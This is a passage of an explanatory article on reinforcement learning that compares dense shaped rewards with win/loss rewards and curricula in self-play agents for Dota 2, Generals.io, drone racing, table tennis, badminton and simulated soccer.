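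Early rewards can also affect how quickly an agent learns later. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), language models learned new tasks faster if their earlier rewards had depended on their own answers. Models whose earlier rewards had been unrelated to their answers learned about as fast as models with no earlier reward training. These experiments did not test game-playing agents, but if the result also holds for them, a dense reward that responds to every movement could speed up later learning from match results, apart from any particular skill it teaches.

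Single-agent experiments also leave out the effect of other learning agents. When a single agent's reward changes, its environment stays the same, so a better policy earns more reward as soon as the agent finds it. In self-play, the other agents have learned from the same early reward. An agent gains nothing by switching to a better convention while its teammate still follows the old one, but it can gain by changing its policy to exploit an opponent's old weakness. The same leftover habit can therefore last much longer between teammates than between opponents.

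## Can self-play start from the win/loss reward alone?

Self-play can start from the win/loss reward alone if early agents win often enough for the results to guide their learning. In 2026, Straka and colleagues trained an agent only on wins and losses, and it became the best player of the online war game Generals.io. But like most agents trained without a dense reward, it had other help getting its first wins.

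### Dota 2 without the shaped reward

Berner and colleagues ran a small test in which they trained a Dota 2 agent on only the win/loss reward. The agent still reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for their hand-scripted bot. With a gap that large, the agent would beat the bot almost every time. The test probably took place after April 2019, when a team member said OpenAI hadn't tried win/loss training with full teams.

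The agent trained on the win/loss reward alone needed much more training data than one trained with the shaped reward. It also played the opening worse, though it learned to coordinate fights late in the game. It was rated about 100 points below the version that beat the world champions, but the test was too small to show how good such an agent could become.

For this run, the team lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, because at 180 seconds the reward for winning can hardly influence how the agent learns to play the opening. With the one-hour horizon, a win 45 minutes away keeps about 47 percent of its value. A longer horizon also makes the return noisier, so some of the slow learning may come from the horizon and not from the missing rewards.

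The opening is probably weak because of how the training program calculates advantages. It scores an action mostly by how the predicted result changes over the next few seconds. The network therefore has to learn which late positions lead to wins, then which earlier positions lead to those, and so on back to the opening. With a reward for gold or experience, the agent gets feedback on a useful action within seconds.

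Dota 2 may also be an easier game to start without a dense reward than sumo or penalty kicks. Creeps attack enemy buildings without help from the heroes, so a match between two unskilled teams can still move toward a result. The researchers also randomized the heroes' starting level, gold and strength in training games, partly to encourage exploration, and apparently kept doing so in this test.

### Shaped and unshaped agents in Generals.io

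Generals.io players build armies by holding land and *castles*, cells that produce extra units. An agent can therefore try to capture the enemy base early or to gain an advantage in land and units first.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, found that a shaped reward affected this choice. They first trained a network to imitate human players and then improved it by self-play. Their shaped reward was potential-based, so in theory it left the best policies unchanged. The potential was

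$$\Phi = 0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}},$$

where each $\phi$ is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The agent gained reward for pulling ahead and lost it again for falling back.

Without reward shaping, self-play quickly produced an agent that spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The agent trained with shaping took fewer risks, built up its position, and won 71.9 percent of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent.

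That figure probably overstates the difference in general strength. The shaped agent won 73.6 percent of its games against the original imitation agent, and the unshaped agent won 68.8 percent. Those results put the two only about 41 Elo points apart, which would predict a 56 percent win rate for the shaped agent against the unshaped one. The shaped agent seems to have been especially good at punishing the unshaped agent's reckless attacks. The comparison also used only one agent of each kind, so the 2,000 games don't measure how much the outcome depended on luck in training.

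Straka and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with eight agents that had never seen a human game. Four trained on win/loss alone, and four also got a potential-based reward with

$$\Phi = 0.3\,c\!\left(\frac{\ln(a/a')}{\ln 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,c\!\left(\frac{\ln(l/l')}{\ln 1.3}\right).$$

Here $a$ and $l$ are the agent's army and land, $a'$ and $l'$ are the opponent's, and $c$ limits values to between −1 and 1. An army 60 percent larger than the opponent's adds the maximum 0.3 points, and so does 30 percent more land. The potential drops to zero when the game ends, so an agent that wins from a position worth 0.6 gets 1 point for the win and loses the 0.6. If the players start level, the rewards in a game the agent wins add up to exactly 1 point, however it won.

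Each agent trained on one GPU for 48 hours, or about 10,000 iterations. The researchers then played 104 saved versions of the eight agents against one another.

| Iterations | Average Elo lead of the shaped agents | Games they won against the unshaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 | Below zero | |
| 5,000 | 149 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 93 | 65% |

The shaped agent's early deficit makes sense because training started with the two bases very close together. A beginner could win by walking a few cells, and a reward for land and army size may have distracted it from doing so. The shaped reward became useful once the bases were farther apart, and the shaped agent was ahead in all four pairs of runs from 2,500 to 6,000 iterations.

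By 10,000 iterations, the shaped agent led by 219 and 152 points in two of the four pairs, while the other two were about level, at +2 and −1. The remaining average lead of 93 points is uncertain, because with only four pairs its standard error is about 55 points. The best unshaped agent now rated above two of the four shaped ones.

### The full-scale agent

The agent that Straka and colleagues put online trained with the win/loss reward alone for seven days on four GPUs. It trained on about 40 billion turns, compared with 2.6 billion for each agent in the test of shaping. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the Generals.io community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67. It also beat the other top-rated human 32 to 18 and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months online.

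A dense reward therefore isn't necessary for superhuman play in this game, even though the agent's self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. But the researchers didn't train a shaped agent on the same scale, and it might have been even stronger or reached the same level in fewer days. Extrapolating from the trend in their results, Straka and colleagues suspect that the benefit of shaping would keep shrinking with more training.

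The new agent also beat the shaped agent from 2025 by 22 games to 1, and the one loss was due to a connection failure. This is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because the new agent also had a different network, about 17 times as many GPU hours, newer GPUs and a much faster simulator. The two studies are compatible if shaping mainly saves training time. A researcher with one GPU and a day or two has a good reason to use shaping, but it may not be worth using in a run of forty billion turns.

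The agent also used a discount factor of 1, which suited the win/loss reward because a win counted fully however far away it was. This was practical because the training program cut off very long games.

The agent also learned only from the quarter of its moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. In many positions the outcome is already decided, and with a win/loss reward the moves there have advantages near zero. Skipping these moves leaves time for more games. In a separate 24-hour test, agents that skipped a quarter, half or three quarters of their moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points above agents that learned from all of them. That lead is at least as large as the one from shaping, although ratings from the two tests aren't directly comparable. The eight agents in the shaping test learned from every move, so the win/loss agents among them didn't have this benefit.

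### Drones that earned points for gates

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) go further in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* and argue that a dense reward can make agents worse. They compared four ways of training small drones to race through a series of gates.

| Training | Main reward |
|---|---|
| Dense, alone | Progress toward the next gate |
| Sparse, alone | Passing gates and completing laps |
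| Dense, with an opponent | Progress toward the next gate, plus progress relative to the opponent |
| Sparse, with an opponent | Passing gates and completing laps, with more for the leader |

The researchers then raced the drones against each other in simulation on two tracks, each with and without obstacles. The drone trained competitively on the sparse reward won 91.17 percent of its races on average. Without obstacles, it beat the drone that had trained alone on the dense reward in all 50 races on a figure-eight course and 42 of 50 on a more complex one. Its lowest win rates, 62 and 66 percent, came on the figure-eight course against the other two drones. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these results to the opponents sometimes flying into it or behaving in ways it hadn't encountered in training.

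The tests of drones flying alone help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of competition. The table shows how often a drone completed three laps.

| Track | Dense, alone | Sparse, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

Without obstacles, a drone training alone did better with the dense reward, and its laps took 11 to 13 percent longer with the sparse one. On the figure-eight course with obstacles, changing the reward alone raised the success rate from 0 to 98 percent without an opponent. On the complex course with obstacles, neither reward worked without an opponent, so success there seems to have come from competition.

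Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the dense reward's failure to its penalty for moving away from the next gate, which a drone has to do to get around an obstacle. Over a whole lap, though, such a detour loses very little reward, because the drone regains on the return what it lost on the way out. The failure more likely comes from exploration, because a drone early in training that turns away from the gate loses reward immediately and may crash before it can regain it.

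The successful reward scored events throughout the race, so it was not a win/loss reward, although Pasumarti and colleagues describe it as sparse and as a reward for winning. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race and 0.1 for each step in contact with something. A penalty for commanding fast rotations applied at every step, which makes that part of the reward dense.

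A lap includes six gate passages, so a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points and one that trails throughout earns 30. The trailing drone gets points roughly once a second for flying the course, even if it loses every race. This solves the problem of learning before the first win much as OpenAI Five's reward for towers did, by rewarding steps that a racer has to complete anyway. The gate reward doesn't specify a path between gates, which probably explains why it caused less trouble around obstacles than the progress reward.

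The reward also directly encourages overtaking, because a drone that takes the lead before a gate earns 10 points there instead of 5. The paper's claim that overtaking and blocking emerged without an explicit reward is therefore only partly right. Flying fast is a better example of emergent behavior, because the reward has no term for speed. The drone averaged 5.9 meters per second against an active opponent but slowed to 5.3 after the opponent had crashed.

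The comparison also slightly favors competitive training, because it produces two networks and the researchers kept the one that had earned more reward, whereas solo training produced only one. They also raced physical drones, but only three times per pair. On the complex course, the drone trained competitively with sparse rewards won two races against the drone trained alone with dense rewards and drew the third.

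### Dense rewards that designers kept

Humanoids still generally start with a dense reward or other preparation. The clearest recent failure without either is in *RoboStriker*, where humanoid boxers rarely landed a punch when they went straight into self-play.

In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in stages to play table tennis. The robot first learned to hit incoming balls to chosen points on the table, with dense rewards for good contact, accurate landing, posture and safety. Next, it practiced rallying against an earlier copy of itself. The researchers then froze these motor skills and trained a second network by self-play to decide where to aim.

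This second network got +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. It also got 0.02 for every legal return, and another 0.02 if the ball landed in the region it had chosen. The landing bonus faded linearly to zero over the first 2,000 updates, while the bonus for legal returns stayed.

The permanent bonus has the same flaw as the standing bonus in sumo, but to a much lesser degree. Suppose a player has a shot that is certain to win the rally. Playing one more return first would add 0.02 points, but the delay would reduce the value of the win by 0.01 points at the discount factor of 0.99. The extra exchange is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of losing the point is below about 0.5 percent. Real rallies are riskier than that, so the bonus should hardly affect how the robot plays.

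The trained network won 89 percent of points against a player that always aimed at the center and 73 percent against one that always aimed as far as possible from its opponent. All the players had the same motor skills, so the network's choice of targets must explain its advantage. The robot also won three games, each played to 11 points, against a recreational human player. Dong and colleagues report no run that used only the result of the point as the reward, so they may not have needed the bonuses in this last stage.

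Some designers of video-game agents also still use dense rewards. Zihan Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes one for FightLadder, a platform for training agents in two-player fighting games. Win/loss training might still work there, because rounds in such games are usually short and even random button presses can land a blow, so beginners should win some rounds.

### What produced the first wins instead

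Straka and colleagues got their first wins by moving the bases closer together. If an army moves in a random direction each turn, it has a 1 in 16 chance of following a given path to a base two steps away, but about a 1 in 17 billion chance for a base 17 steps away. A random player has many attempts and many possible paths, so its true chances are higher, but it is still far less likely to reach the distant base.

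Their curriculum had five stages, in which the distance between the bases was 2 to 6 steps, 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and finally 17 to 28, as in real games. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 percent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. Because this opponent never changed, the researchers needed no fixed timetable and avoided the problem that kept the Pommerman formula out of self-play.

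All eight agents in the reward-shaping test used this curriculum of easier starting positions, so the test shows what a dense reward adds to the curriculum, but not whether a dense reward could replace it.

In 2025, Straka and Schmid relied on human games. From 347,000 recorded games, they selected 16,320 that included at least one highly rated player, then trained the network for three hours to predict each player's next move. The agent could already beat mediocre players, so its self-play games had winners from the start. But other players could easily exploit its narrow style.

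Researchers can also train an agent's teacher themselves. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar did this in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), using the two-against-two soccer simulator of Liu and colleagues. One agent first learned to score on an empty field, then became the fixed opponent for a second agent. The second agent then supplied the opponents for a team of two.

Each new agent also learned from its opponents' experience. In one-against-one games, half of its training data came from the opponent, and in two-against-two games, two thirds did. A beginner could therefore learn from goals it hadn't scored. Samtani and colleagues report skilled play after fewer than 40 million steps, about a thousandth of what the earlier soccer agents had needed. They also designed a dense reward for approaching the ball and moving it toward the goal, so the staged training didn't simply replace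 shaping.

In other cases, designers give the agent skills it would otherwise have to discover. *ShuttleArena* (Peize Ding, 2026) trained simulated badminton players using a reward only for the result of each rally. The players didn't have to learn to run or swing a racket. A hand-written controller moved them around the court, and they chose from a limited set of interception points, shots and positions to return to. The simulator also changed impossible shots into feasible ones.

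Each training episode was one rally, not a full game to 21 points, so the agent learned the result after a few strokes. Even a rally between two beginners has a winner once one of them misses the shuttlecock. Ding also made between 5 and 10 percent of the opponents hand-written players to preserve basic skills. With this much help, a sparse reward can work from the beginning, but the agent has much less left to learn from it.

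### Help that ends and help that stays

These methods still rely on human design, but they move it from the reward into the starting positions, the opponents, the data or the available actions. An important difference between them is how long the designers' choices keep affecting the agent.

| System | Help besides the match result | Still in place at the end of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Generals.io, 2026 | Bases that start close together | No |
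| Generals.io, 2025 | Imitation of human games | No |
| | Potential-based reward | Yes |
| Drone racing | Points for gates, penalties for crashes and fast rotations | Yes |
| Table tennis | Motor skills from dense rewards | Yes, frozen |
| | Bonus for hitting the chosen region | No |
| Badminton | Movement controller and fixed set of shots | Yes |

Straka and colleagues needed very little knowledge of good play to design their curriculum. They had to know that a nearby base is easier to capture, but not how much land or how large an army a player should have. By the last stage, the agent was playing the real game for the real reward, and training could still change every part of its network.

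Such a curriculum can still influence what an agent learns first. When the bases are two steps apart, rushing at the enemy works very well and building up land is pointless. If this left the 2026 agent with a habit of attacking too early, the habit wasn't strong enough for the best human players to exploit. The designers also built their knowledge into the network's inputs, which included where the agent had last seen enemy units and how long ago.

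Imitation brings in much more human knowledge, because the agent begins with people's openings and habits, but further self-play can quickly change them. The unshaped agent of 2025 and the shaped agent started from the same imitation of human play, but the unshaped agent soon began attacking constantly, while the shaped agent became more cautious. In this case the reward during self-play affected style more than the shared starting point did.

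Frozen skills limit the finished agent more than a fading dense reward does. During competitive training, the table-tennis robot can learn to aim somewhere new, but it can't learn a new stroke, even one that would win more points. In sumo, match results could still change how the humanoids stood and moved after the standing bonus had faded.
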